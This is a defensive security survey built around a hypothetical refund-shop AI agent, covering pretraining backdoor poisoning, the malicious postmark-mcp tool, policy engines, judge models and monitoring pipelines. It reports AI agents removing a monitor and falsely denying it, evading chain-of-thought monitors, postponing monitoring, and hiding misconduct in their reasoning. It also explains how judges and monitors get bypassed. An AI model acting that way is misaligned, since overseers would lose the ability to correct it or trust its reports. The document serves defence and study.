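The experiment leaves a large gap for anyone running an agent. Its backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but less serious than a wrong payment. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Their largest model was also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

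Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since filled part of the gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to train the models into agents that run commands on a computer, and the backdoor survived. When the trigger was a certain kind of ordinary file path, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced a command to download and run an outsider's program for 92.7% of test prompts.

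That figure counts a prompt as a success for the attacker if any one of 32 attempts produced the command. The attack also used roughly half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training data. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rarer trigger, the success rate was 1.4% in a single training run. So an attacker can plant a harmful action this way, but nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a customer who ran such tests before buying a model would not notice the poisoning.

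Could an attacker get the documents into the training data at all? Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments left on public web pages. They simulated the comments rather than posting any, and multiplied three probabilities:

0.034 (the page has a comment section) × 0.719 (the comment survives text extraction) × 0.055 (the page survives filtering) ≈ 0.0013

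At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which is within reach of automated posting.

Studies disagree on how well planted behaviour survives later training. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found that larger models kept less of it after clean fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of their backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted in fine-tuning, but the same kind of training had almost no effect in Hu and colleagues' models. These experiments differ in what they planted, when, and how they measured it, so they do not settle what would happen in a large commercial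 model.

The refund shop can do little about any of this at the source, because it rents its model and knows only the AI company's name and a version number about its origin. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run than to guarantee clean data. The shop can also make those checks, whatever text the model learned from.

### When an approved tool turns harmful

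Threat C, the refund tool that changes after approval, is the hardest test for provenance. In the rug pulls that Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe, the harmful code either lies dormant until after the review or arrives in a later update. Comparing the current file with the approved one can reveal an update, but not dormant code, which was already in the approved file.

The Postmark incident, which Chu placed in the ecosystem layer, began in September 2025, when someone published an MCP server for sending email, called postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry of software packages. According to the security company Koi, the server worked properly up to version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address belonging to the developer. OSV's public record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), confirms the version number.

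The postmark-mcp package was harmless for only about two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the harmful version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* gives the same date for the update. Koi, by contrast, describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work and suggests that such a package can be harmless for months before it becomes malicious. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, so the harmful version was out for about eight days before the public warning.

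The number of victims is uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use, which gives about 300 organisations. Koi calls this a guess, and it sells a product that blocks such packages.

The package was also an imitation. Postmark had no part in it and had never published its own server on npm. A user who required Postmark's signature would therefore have rejected even the harmless versions, while one who accepted the package publisher's signature would have accepted version 1.0.16 too, because the same person published them all.

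Pinning the version would have protected someone who installed the package on 16 September, before the extra line was added, but would have kept the theft going for someone who installed it on the 18th. A second review before each update had the best chance of catching the change, provided the reviewer compared the code of the two versions, where one new line would have stood out. Comparing the tool's descriptions would not have helped, since according to Koi nothing else had changed.

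After Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm, but the copies on users' computers kept working. Users had to know they had the package to remove it, and Koi says companies seldom list MCP servers in their inventories.

The refund shop could meet the same problem in several forms, and the controls do not catch the same ones:

| How the tool becomes harmful | Signature check | Fixed version | Review before each update |
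|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters the file after the supplier signs it | Catches it | Catches it, if the shop fixed the hash of a clean copy | May catch it |
| A stranger publishes under a familiar name | Catches it only if the shop requires the real supplier's key | Does not catch it | Catches it if the reviewer checks the publisher |
| The supplier releases a harmful update | Does not catch it | Keeps it out until the shop updates | Catches it if the reviewer understands the changed code |
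| The approved version contains dormant harmful code | Does not catch it | Keeps the code in place | Does not catch it, as nothing has changed |
| The supplier changes the code on its own server | Does not catch it | Does not catch it | Does not catch it, as the shop never sees the code |

Products that promise to detect rug pulls need the same scrutiny. Rostamzadeh and colleagues list MCP-Scan, which checks tool descriptions and settings before a tool runs and can pin the approved versions. It can detect a rewritten description, but not new code behind an unchanged one. This is how postmark-mcp worked, and the payment company's server could change the same way at any time. For dormant code and remote servers, the shop has to rely on monitoring what the tool does when it runs.

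### Trusted senders and hostile text

A valid signature shows that a file came from the holder of a key and has not changed since it was signed, but not that the file is safe to run or that the signer had read it.

Text poses another problem because the sender often didn't write it. Suppose a long-standing customer forwards an email from a delivery company to a shop to prove that her kettle arrived broken. Her account is genuine and her message is unaltered, so the shop's software correctly labels it as coming from a known customer. But the forwarded email contains instructions to pay £400 to a stranger, which she never noticed.

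The shop's own staff can make the same mistake. If the returns manager copies a paragraph from a supplier's website into the returns policy, the label will name the manager as the source, because no system recorded the copying. The shop can ask staff to enter the original source. When it knows both the sender and the author of forwarded text, it can give the text the trust level of whichever it trusts less, but it often won't know the author. It can still use labels to decide whose documents count as policy, but no sender, even one the shop knows well, should be able to cause a payment just by sending text.

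## Mediation: checking each action before it takes effect

If no email should be able to cause a payment by itself, separate software has to check each payment the model proposes. Engineers worked out what such software needs long before language models existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, dealt with computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The defences of the time kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel was more worried about an authorised user who could write a program to take control of it. A shop that lets a model read strangers' emails has a similar problem, because the model has legitimate access and the shop can't be sure what it will request.

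The panel's remedy was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Any program that is not subject to these checks becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse and test completely.

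Commercial systems of the time failed this test. The HIS 635 computer, for example, had hardware that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check for most of the work the operating system did on the user's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not solve the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

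In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned "always invoked" into a general design principle, complete mediation, under which a system checks the authority behind every access to every object. They warned that this requires a reliable way to identify who made each request. They also distrusted reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012), Smith concluded that some of their principles had become staples of security practice but that complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

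### One refund, from proposal to payment

Suppose a customer writes that her £35 kettle arrived broken. The assistant finds the order and proposes a refund. The proposal goes to a policy engine, a program that holds the shop's rules and applies them to each tool call. It runs separately from the model and makes four checks:

1. **Identity.** The engine establishes which agent is asking, and for which customer. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, treats the requester as a chain of people and programs that have passed authority along. The agent gets only the permissions that every link holds, K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ. The shop lets the assistant pay refunds in general, but this customer can claim only on her own orders, so the assistant can refund only those while it handles her email.
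2. **Arguments.** The engine looks up the order in the shop's own database. It checks that the customer paid £35, that nobody has refunded the order already, and that the money will go back to the account it came from.
3. **Source.** The engine reads the labels that the provenance controls attached. If the refund relies on a returns policy of unknown origin, it fails here.
4. **Limits.** The engine adds the £35 to the totals for this customer and for the day, and compares them with the maximum.

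The engine then allows the refund, refuses it, or sends it to an employee. Tallam adds other outcomes, such as rewriting the request, delaying it until a condition is met, or reversing an action already taken. Reversal works poorly for payments because the recipient may have spent the money or closed the account.

The engine uses the payment key only after it has allowed the refund, and it attaches the key to the exact request it checked. The shop stores the key where neither the model nor the software around it can read it, so every payment has to go through the engine. If the assistant's own software held the key, a successful injection or an ordinary programming mistake could produce a payment that bypassed the rules. The engine also has to repeat its checks if the assistant resends a request after a lost connection. Otherwise it might reuse its earlier approval and pay the £35 twice.

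As Anderson pointed out, the reference monitor depends on something else to identify the user correctly. Email sender addresses can be forged, so the shop's first check is only as reliable as its method of linking an email to a customer account.

### Default deny, least privilege and sandboxing

Under default deny, the engine refuses every action that no rule allows. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the effect of a mistake under this approach with the effect of one in a list of forbidden actions. If the shop forgets to permit something legitimate, the assistant fails to do it and a customer complains. Nobody notices when the shop leaves a harmful action off a list of forbidden ones, because the assistant still works normally.

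Least privilege means giving each program only the access its job requires. The shop could remove the account number from the refund tool, so that the tool can only return money to the account that paid. The assistant then could not carry out threat A's request to pay £400 to a stranger. The shop could also limit the assistant to orders under the address the complaint came from. This would prevent most cases of threat D, because the second Martin's order would never enter the text the model works from.

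Many tools grant more access than the task needs. In one of Tallam's examples, a user asks for a summary of a single email thread, but the connection to the mail server lets the agent read the entire mailbox. The policy has to narrow that access for each task because the tool's supplier has not.

In a sandbox, the operating system lets a running program open only certain files and contact only certain addresses, regardless of the program's code. This helps with tools that the shop runs itself, because an altered tool cannot send customer data to an address that the sandbox blocks. However, it would probably not have stopped the theft by postmark-mcp, since a blind copy leaves through the same email service as the original message. It also does not protect against threat C when the payment company changes the code on its own server.

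### When the checker is itself a model

A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same request, and a programmer can test it against every kind of request it covers. But some questions are hard to write as a rule, such as whether a refund makes sense given what the customer wrote, so developers also use a second language model to judge the first one's actions.

In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) measured how well such checks work. Ge's design has four layers: a sandbox, a judge that compares each tool call with the original task, restricted permissions for messages between agents, and a log that nobody can alter. In the main experiment, five language models were each tested as the judge, which received a task and a proposed tool call and either allowed or blocked the call. The test set contained 457 malicious calls of the kind that prompt injection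 or poisoned documents produce, and 464 harmless ones, in Chinese and in English translation.

The judges blocked between 93.0% and 98.5% of the malicious calls, but they also blocked between 3.2% and 37.7% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, raised the fewest false alarms, though its rate was 12.3% in English compared with 3.2% in Chinese. Having a second model recheck every blocked call cut false alarms in English to 6.7% and still stopped 92.6% of the attacks, but took about three seconds per call.

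Ge also ran 100 calls through all four layers together. The system blocked 96% of the malicious calls and 16% of the harmless ones. The median delay was 980 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the judge. Every block came from the judge, so the 96% measures only that control, though the other layers may limit other kinds of damage.

These attacks were not designed to get past a judge. When Ge wrote 30 new ones for that purpose, GPT-4o-mini blocked only 50% of them and two other judges blocked 63%. Calls that included a claim of someone's authority were the hardest to catch. Thirty examples are too few to give a precise rate, but the drop is large, and a real attacker could keep trying new wordings.

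A judge model can't meet Anderson's third requirement, because nobody knows how to test a language model completely. If the assistant is also a language model, the two may miss the same problems. Judge models are slow too, whereas Tallam's policy engine, which uses fixed rules, took roughly 5 to 15 microseconds per decision in a simulation that left out the time for real database lookups. A sensible arrangement lets fixed rules decide whatever they can and leaves only the rest to the judge model.

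### CaMeL and the separation of plan from data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) controls tool calls without asking a model whether text is hostile. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program that sets out every step of the task. A second model extracts values from the untrusted text but can't give the first model instructions. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

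The refund shop would supply the trusted request, which is to read the email, find the order, and refund it if the policy allows. The planning model turns this request into a program without seeing the email. If the email contains hidden instructions to pay £400, they reach only the second model, which can at worst return a wrong order number or amount. The attacker can't add a step to the program, and the policy can refuse any payment whose destination came from an email.

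Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, and 629 security tests. An attack counts as successful if the agent does what the attacker wanted. According to Tallam, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Two injections still succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines both. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's text, and AgentDojo's scoring wrongly counted the matching words as a successful attack. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports the same false positive as the only failure of another design, TACIT. In the other, the agent made a payment by following instructions in a document, a kind of attack that CaMeL's designers had excluded from those they meant to stop.

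That second case is the usual one for the refund shop, because every complaint is a document requesting money. CaMeL can prevent an email from changing the steps of the task, but a customer's false claim that her kettle broke is data, just as a true claim would be. The rules can check whether she bought a kettle and how much she paid, but not whether it works.

### How many tasks the rules cost

*The LLMbda Calculus* also includes new runs of CaMeL. Some injections got through when CaMeL's policy checks were off. Turning the checks on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer tasks. The seven-point loss in the original evaluation is therefore not a reliable guide to what another operator would lose.

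Two other designs reduced agents' performance less in their developers' tests. Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against fixed rules. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0% in Progent's revised evaluation. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on attacks that use the right tool with the wrong details. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and an attacker's message proposes the same payment to a different account. Checking only the tool's name and the amount would allow both payments, so ToolFence also checks whether the recipient came from the bill the user specified. With one model, it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0% and lowered task completion by 2.0 percentage points. In a smaller timing test, tasks took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence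 as without it, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found much higher costs. It used one enforcement system, FORGE, to apply two policies to the same agent. One set rules for individual actions and arguments, and the other was an information-flow policy from an earlier system, FIDES.

| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
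|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 84% | 77% |
| Progent | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| FORGE with rules for actions and arguments | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 83.7% | 33.2% |

The rows come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the designs. But the two FORGE rows share an agent, a benchmark and an enforcement system, and the agent completed almost twice as many tasks under the better policy. How much mediation reduces task completion evidently depends largely on how well the rules fit the work. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports similar evidence for command-line agents, where a baseline with strict yes-or-no rules often blocked safe actions.

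One reply to this objection is that an agent under attack may complete more tasks with rules than without them, because the attack no longer diverts it. Progent's completion rate under attack rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, but FORGE's fell from 72.5% to 63.8% with the better of its policies. Tallam argues that the comparison is wrong, because a regulated company would never deploy the unprotected agent. That is plausible for a bank, but it is a prediction that Tallam hasn't tested on a live system.

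Better engineering can recover some of the loss. CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before it receives any tool output, so it needs the output's format in advance. AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't include that format, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that adding it was necessary for reasonable results. ToolFence addresses another common cause, legitimate steps that nobody foresaw. If no rule covers a tool call, an isolated model decides whether the user's request requires it, and the fixed rules then check any permission the model grants.

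The refund shop's assistant should also fail fewer tasks because of these checks than a general assistant would. It has only a few tools and does the same job all day, so someone can write the rules by hand and correct them when they block a legitimate refund.

### Mediation coverage

A check on the final tool call comes late in the agent's work. Tallam identifies seven points at which software could intervene:

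1. The agent forms a plan.
2. It retrieves information.
3. It selects a tool.
4. It fills in the arguments.
5. The call leaves the system and takes effect.
6. The result comes back to the agent.
7. The system seals the record of what happened.

Mediation coverage is the number of these points at which an implementation can act, divided by seven. A system that can intervene only when the call takes effect scores 1/7, or about 14%. This is the most common arrangement, because the tool call is a natural place to insert a check. The call is also the last point at which blocking an action leaves nothing to undo. By then, though, the engine has little information about the reason for the action. A check on the plan could reveal that an agent asked to summarise emails is also going to send one, but most current software for running agents doesn't support such a check.

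The refund shop's policy engine scores 1/7. Also restricting which orders the assistant can retrieve raises the score to 2/7 and adds some protection against mixing up customers.

A higher score doesn't always mean better protection, because the measure weights all seven points equally. A system that can act at every point except the fifth scores 6/7, but may send out a payment that differs from the one it checked. The score also doesn't measure whether every tool is subject to the checks. If the assistant can issue store credit through a second tool that bypasses the engine, the refund tool's score stays the same, even though the shop has broken the oldest rule of mediation, that every action must be checked. Tallam proposes separately measuring how many attacks a system stops, which is closer to what the shop needs to know.

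### A fraud made of permitted actions

Threat E, the stream of small refunds, gets past any checker that evaluates one action at a time, because each £12 claim is valid by itself.

Tallam discusses a similar threat. A company requires human approval for refunds above a certain amount, and its support agent reaches the same total through a series of smaller credits. Tallam proposes attaching the approval rule to the effect, paying out value, rather than to any particular tool. This stops the agent from avoiding the refund rule by issuing credits, but it may not stop the agent from splitting a large payout into small ones. If the shop requires approval for every payout, an employee has to look at each £12 claim and will find nothing wrong with it. If it requires approval only for large payouts, the small ones still go through unless the engine adds them up.

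The engine therefore needs to keep records for weeks and add up the right quantities. ToolFence can set a budget for each task, but it grants authority afresh for every task so that an old approval can't justify a new action. This protects well against injection but does nothing to stop a fraudster whose every claim starts a new task. The table shows how much a fraudster making thirty £12 claims in a week would receive under different rules.

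| Rule | All claims from one customer | One claim from each of thirty accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Each refund must match an order | £360 | £360 |
| A person approves refunds above £200 | £360 | £360 |
| At most £50 a week per customer | £48 | £360 |
| At most £50 a week per delivery address | £48 if all the orders went to one address | £48 if the accounts share an address, £360 if none do |

The limit per address works only if someone thinks to set one, and a fraudster with thirty addresses can get around it. A weekly ceiling on all refunds would limit the loss whatever the fraudster did, but a £360 fraud may go unnoticed among the thousands of pounds that the shop pays out anyway. An honest customer whose £60 lamp arrives broken would exceed the £50 limit with her first claim, so the engine should send claims over the limit to an employee instead of refusing them.

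Mediation can prevent this fraud only if the shop has described the pattern in advance. Otherwise, someone has to find it later in the log of allowed refunds.

### Approval fatigue

Sending doubtful cases to a person is less safe than it seems, because people who receive many requests stop reading them. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, which weakens the scrutiny that approval is supposed to provide.

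False alarms make this worse, because attacks are rare. If π is the share of calls that are attacks, the share of blocked calls that really are attacks is:

(interception rate × π) / (interception rate × π + false alarm rate × (1 − π))

Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refund requests a day, ten of which are attacks, and its judge is GPT-4o-mini, performing at the rates Ge measured for English. The judge would block nine or ten of the attacks and about 122 honest requests, so only 7.3% of the blocked requests would be attacks. An employee who approved every blocked request without reading it would be right more than nine times in ten, but would let through every attack the judge had caught.

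One remedy is to review fewer actions. Ge suggests that low-risk calls, such as reading a file, could skip the judge. Tallam proposes keeping the share of actions that go to a person within a target range, because too few approvals leave important actions unreviewed and too many exhaust the reviewers. For the refund shop, fixed rules can settle most cases without a judge or an employee. The shop can also send a random sample of smaller refunds for approval, so that an attacker who asks for £190 can't be certain of avoiding review.

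The approval screen should show facts from the order database beside the original complaint, so the employee can see that the email came from one Martin and the order belongs to the other. The assistant's summary is not enough on its own, because an attacker's email may have influenced it, and a confused assistant will describe its mistake as if it were correct.

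## Monitoring: recording, detecting and responding

Some bad refunds will get past the policy engine, and a tired employee will approve others. The shop depends on monitoring to find them. Monitoring has four steps. Software records what the system does, a detector flags what looks wrong, a person or a fixed rule decides whether the alarm is real, and someone responds before the harm grows.

The share of harmful actions that monitoring contains is a product:

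share contained = r × d × c × s

Here r is the share of harmful actions that the software records, d is the share of those that set off an alert, c is the share of those alerts that the shop judges correctly, and s is the share of those it responds to in time. If each share is 90%, monitoring contains 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of harmful actions. If any share is zero, monitoring contains none of them. For example, a shop that logs every refund but has nobody reading the log has r = 1 and d = 0.

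AI companies have had trouble with several of these links. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), they found that about 10% of the traffic OpenAI meant to monitor from Codex, its coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. When OpenAI's agents built an unauthorised message board that July, monitoring flagged the activity, but Zhan and colleagues recount that its significance was not apparent and the run continued. In late October, alerts to OpenAI's staff still worked only in office hours, except for the most advanced training runs, and OpenAI had switched them off for internal Codex traffic.

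### What a usable record contains

A good record lets someone who was not there work out what the assistant did and what it relied on. For one refund, it would include these entries:

| Entry | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt version | Model release of 3 May, operator's instructions version 12 | Did the mistakes begin after an update? |
| Inputs and their sources | Customer's email, order 5512, returns policy version 7 | Which refunds relied on a forged policy? |
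| Tool call with its arguments | Refund £35 on order 5512 to the original account | What exactly did the assistant request? |
| Credential used | Refund key 2, issued to the assistant | Did anyone use the key outside the assistant? |
| Result | The tool's confirmation and the bank's own entry | Did the money go where the assistant sent it? |
| Link across sessions | Customer's three earlier conversations | Do small claims form a pattern? |

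The log should identify the key without containing it, or anyone who can read the log can also make payments.

Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend keeping every prompt, tool call and response in immutable storage, where entries can be added but not altered (summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*). A log of only the assistant's final replies would be much smaller but almost useless against threat B, because the assistant sends the same email whether it issues a refund under a forged policy or the real one.

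Zhan and colleagues' software records when two steps share a conversation or a store of notes. An investigator can then trace a note planted in the AI system's memory from the session where it was saved to the later session where the system acted on it.

### The agent's own account

A record written by the component under suspicion is weak evidence, as is the assistant's own summary on an approval screen. Hidden instructions in an email can tell the assistant to record that a manager approved the payment. *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's coding agents removed a monitor and then falsely denied doing so.

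Separate software should therefore write the record, and the agent should not be able to switch it off. In Zhan and colleagues' design, a program on each computer relays and logs every message and action between the agents and the outside world. The agents hold no device credentials, so they cannot easily bypass it. METR and Redwood Research found weaker separation at OpenAI. Two settings that the client software attached to its requests could turn monitoring off, and an agent could postpone monitoring indefinitely by never handing control back to the user. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws they found.

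Many models also write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. Monitors that read this reasoning can sometimes detect a plan before the agent carries it out, which they could not do from tool calls alone. But the reasoning is the agent's own account. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo.

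In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning, had become a less reliable source for monitoring. Its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had more control over this reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had seen no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning and judged Astra better aligned than Sol overall, but it concluded that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

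OpenAI also reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. The drop may well reflect better behaviour, but a monitor that relies on written reasoning would also raise fewer flags if the reasoning revealed less. The count alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Incriminating reasoning is still a good reason to investigate. It is the absence of such text that has lost value. Suppose 10 runs in a million are harmful and 60% of those leave incriminating text. A run with clean reasoning then has about 4 chances in a million of being harmful. If only 30% leave such text, the figure is about 7 in a million, hardly better than not reading the reasoning at all. (These percentages are invented for the example.)

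If developers train a model by penalising it whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of avoiding it. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI has observed agents doing this, so it leaves a model's training reward unchanged when a monitor flags something.

### What a detector can see

Detectors examine different amounts of the record, and each of the shop's threats is visible in only some of these views.

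| What the detector examines | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A single output | Threat A, as a payment to an account unconnected with any order | Threat E, because each £12 claim is valid |
| The sequence of actions in a session | Threat D, if the assistant opened one Martin's order while answering the other | Threat B, because the assistant follows its usual steps |
| Many sessions | Threat B, as a rise in refunds without returned goods, and threat E, as claims that share an address | One small refund to the wrong person |
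| Files, programs and network traffic | Threat C, if the shop runs the tool and it contacts an unknown address | Threat C, if the payment company runs the tool |

An agent's individual outputs reveal less the longer it works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. Tests before deployment had missed these failures, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

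The shop's weekly alert is a fixed threshold, the simplest kind of detector. Another kind learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning such a detector. The agent is already running while this data is collected, so if a fraudster is making small claims during that period, the detector may learn to treat them as normal.

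Language models can review whole sessions, but they cost more to run. Probes, which are small classifiers that examine the numbers inside a model while it runs, cost much less. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that there is a clear internal signal when a model gains a reward by cheating instead of doing the task, and that probes can detect this signal in real time. The refund shop can't build a probe, because it rents its model and has no access to those numbers, but it can use its customers' responses. Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) describes how a reasoning model can find unknown failures from the way users respond. For example, the shop could detect threat D when a customer writes back to ask why she has received someone else's refund.

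### Joining agent logs to system events

An agent's log may show that it ran a tool, while the operating system's log shows which files the tool opened and which addresses it contacted. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AScope, a system that combines both logs. In the paper's example, a hidden instruction in an email leads one agent to look up staff addresses and another to send phishing messages to them. Each step looks like ordinary office work when viewed separately from the email.

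AScope matches the two logs by time and builds a graph of which event led to which. It then scores each chain of events:

score = Σ γ^(t_m − t_i) × w(e_i)

The weight w(e_i) is higher if the event involves sensitive data, a critical operation or an untrusted destination. The time of the event is t_i, the time of the last event in the chain is t_m, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of older events. A language model checks whether the chains with the highest scores depart from the user's task, send sensitive data to an untrusted destination, or gain privileges without authority.

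That discount suits an attack that unfolds in minutes better than it suits threat E. If γ were 0.9 per day, a refund from three weeks ago would have only 11% of its original weight.

Cai and colleagues tested AScope on ten attack scenarios they built, each with about 2,000 log entries. It identified 55 of the 72 agents, programs, files and other items involved in the attacks, and wrongly flagged two others. It reconstructed 13 of 23 complete attack paths. Its F1 score, which combines the share of items or paths found with the share of those flagged that were correct, was 85.3% for items and 66.7% for paths. The same language model scored 21.9% for items when given the raw logs without the graph.

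AScope did less well with the agents' logs alone. On 645 runs of the AgentDojo benchmark, it and a rival detector, AlignmentCheck, each found 284 of 288 successful attacks, but AScope flagged 22.7% of the runs in which the attack had failed, compared with 9.8% for AlignmentCheck. Cai and colleagues suggest that AScope needs evidence from the operating system to tell an attempt from a success. This is plausible, but their tests do not isolate the effect. To see what each part of AScope contributed, they removed the graph and two stages of analysis, but not the operating-system events.

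AScope took between 52 and 197 seconds to analyse each scenario, depending on the language model, so a payment could go through before the analysis finished. The combined logs also contain a lot of private information, so Cai and colleagues advise collecting as little as possible and restricting who can read it. Because every scenario contained an attack, the results are little guide to how many false alarms AScope would raise in normal use.

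### Why most alerts are false

That number can decide whether a detector is usable. Imagine a large company whose agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, ten of them harmful. Its detector flags 95% of the harmful calls and only 0.1% of the harmless ones:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.5 / 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, reading a day's alerts takes about 84 hours. That is full-time work for ten or eleven people, and it carries the same risk of fatigue as the shop's approvals.

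A more sensitive detector would barely change this. Even if it found all ten harmful calls, only 1% of the alerts would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the share to 8.7%. The company could also add a second check or monitor fewer calls. Suppose a second check confirms 90% of real alerts and dismisses 98% of false ones, and that 20,000 of the calls make payments, including eight of the ten harmful ones.

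| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real | Harmful calls missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector on all calls | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| Second check on every alert | 8.6 | 20 | 30% | 1.4 |
| One detector on payment calls only | 7.6 | 20 | 28% | 2.4 |
| Second check, payment calls only | 6.8 | 0.4 | 94% | 3.2 |

Both changes make the alerts worth reading, but they also let more harmful calls go undetected. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which calls are skipped. Skipping product searches is probably safe, but skipping changes to the returns policy would hide threat B.

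The second check also has to use different evidence from the first detector. If it reads the same text and makes many of the same mistakes, it might dismiss only half of the false alerts, and under 2% of the remaining alerts would be real.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several such checks. Probes screen the activity using little computing power, and a language model reviews what they flag. If the activity still looks suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the conversation with network logs and other outside evidence before a person is alerted. OpenAI's earlier post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

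OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes to the next stage, to find out what the probes miss. Such a sample takes time to reveal rare failures. In the example above, the single detector misses one harmful call every two days, and a 5% sample would include one of those about every 40 days. Diario TI reports that Anthropic reviews some of its internal traffic only through a 0.2% sample, which gives a harmful session in that traffic a 1 in 500 chance of review.

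### From alert to response

Someone has to decide what an alert means, and they need a deadline. Under the rule OpenAI described in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Similarly, the shop's payment software could suspend refunds whenever the accountant leaves a serious alert unanswered for half an hour, although honest customers would sometimes have to wait until the next morning for their money.

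The shop then has several ways to respond:

- **Stop the session.** This ends the current task, but other sessions may still use a forged document or a planted note.
- **Revoke credentials.** Without a valid key, the assistant can't pay anyone, even if it keeps running. All legitimate refunds that use the same key stop too.
- **Block outgoing traffic.** This can keep customer data from leaving the shop's computers, but it can't control what happens on the payment company's server.
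- **Roll back.** The shop can restore an earlier version of the knowledge base, though not money that a fraudster has already spent.
- **Notify.** The bank may be able to freeze a payment, and the payment company can inspect its own code.

Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend combining measures like these and freezing the agent's state so investigators can examine it. The shop would do this by copying the assistant's memory before restoring an older version. They also recommend circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent when it passes a set threshold.

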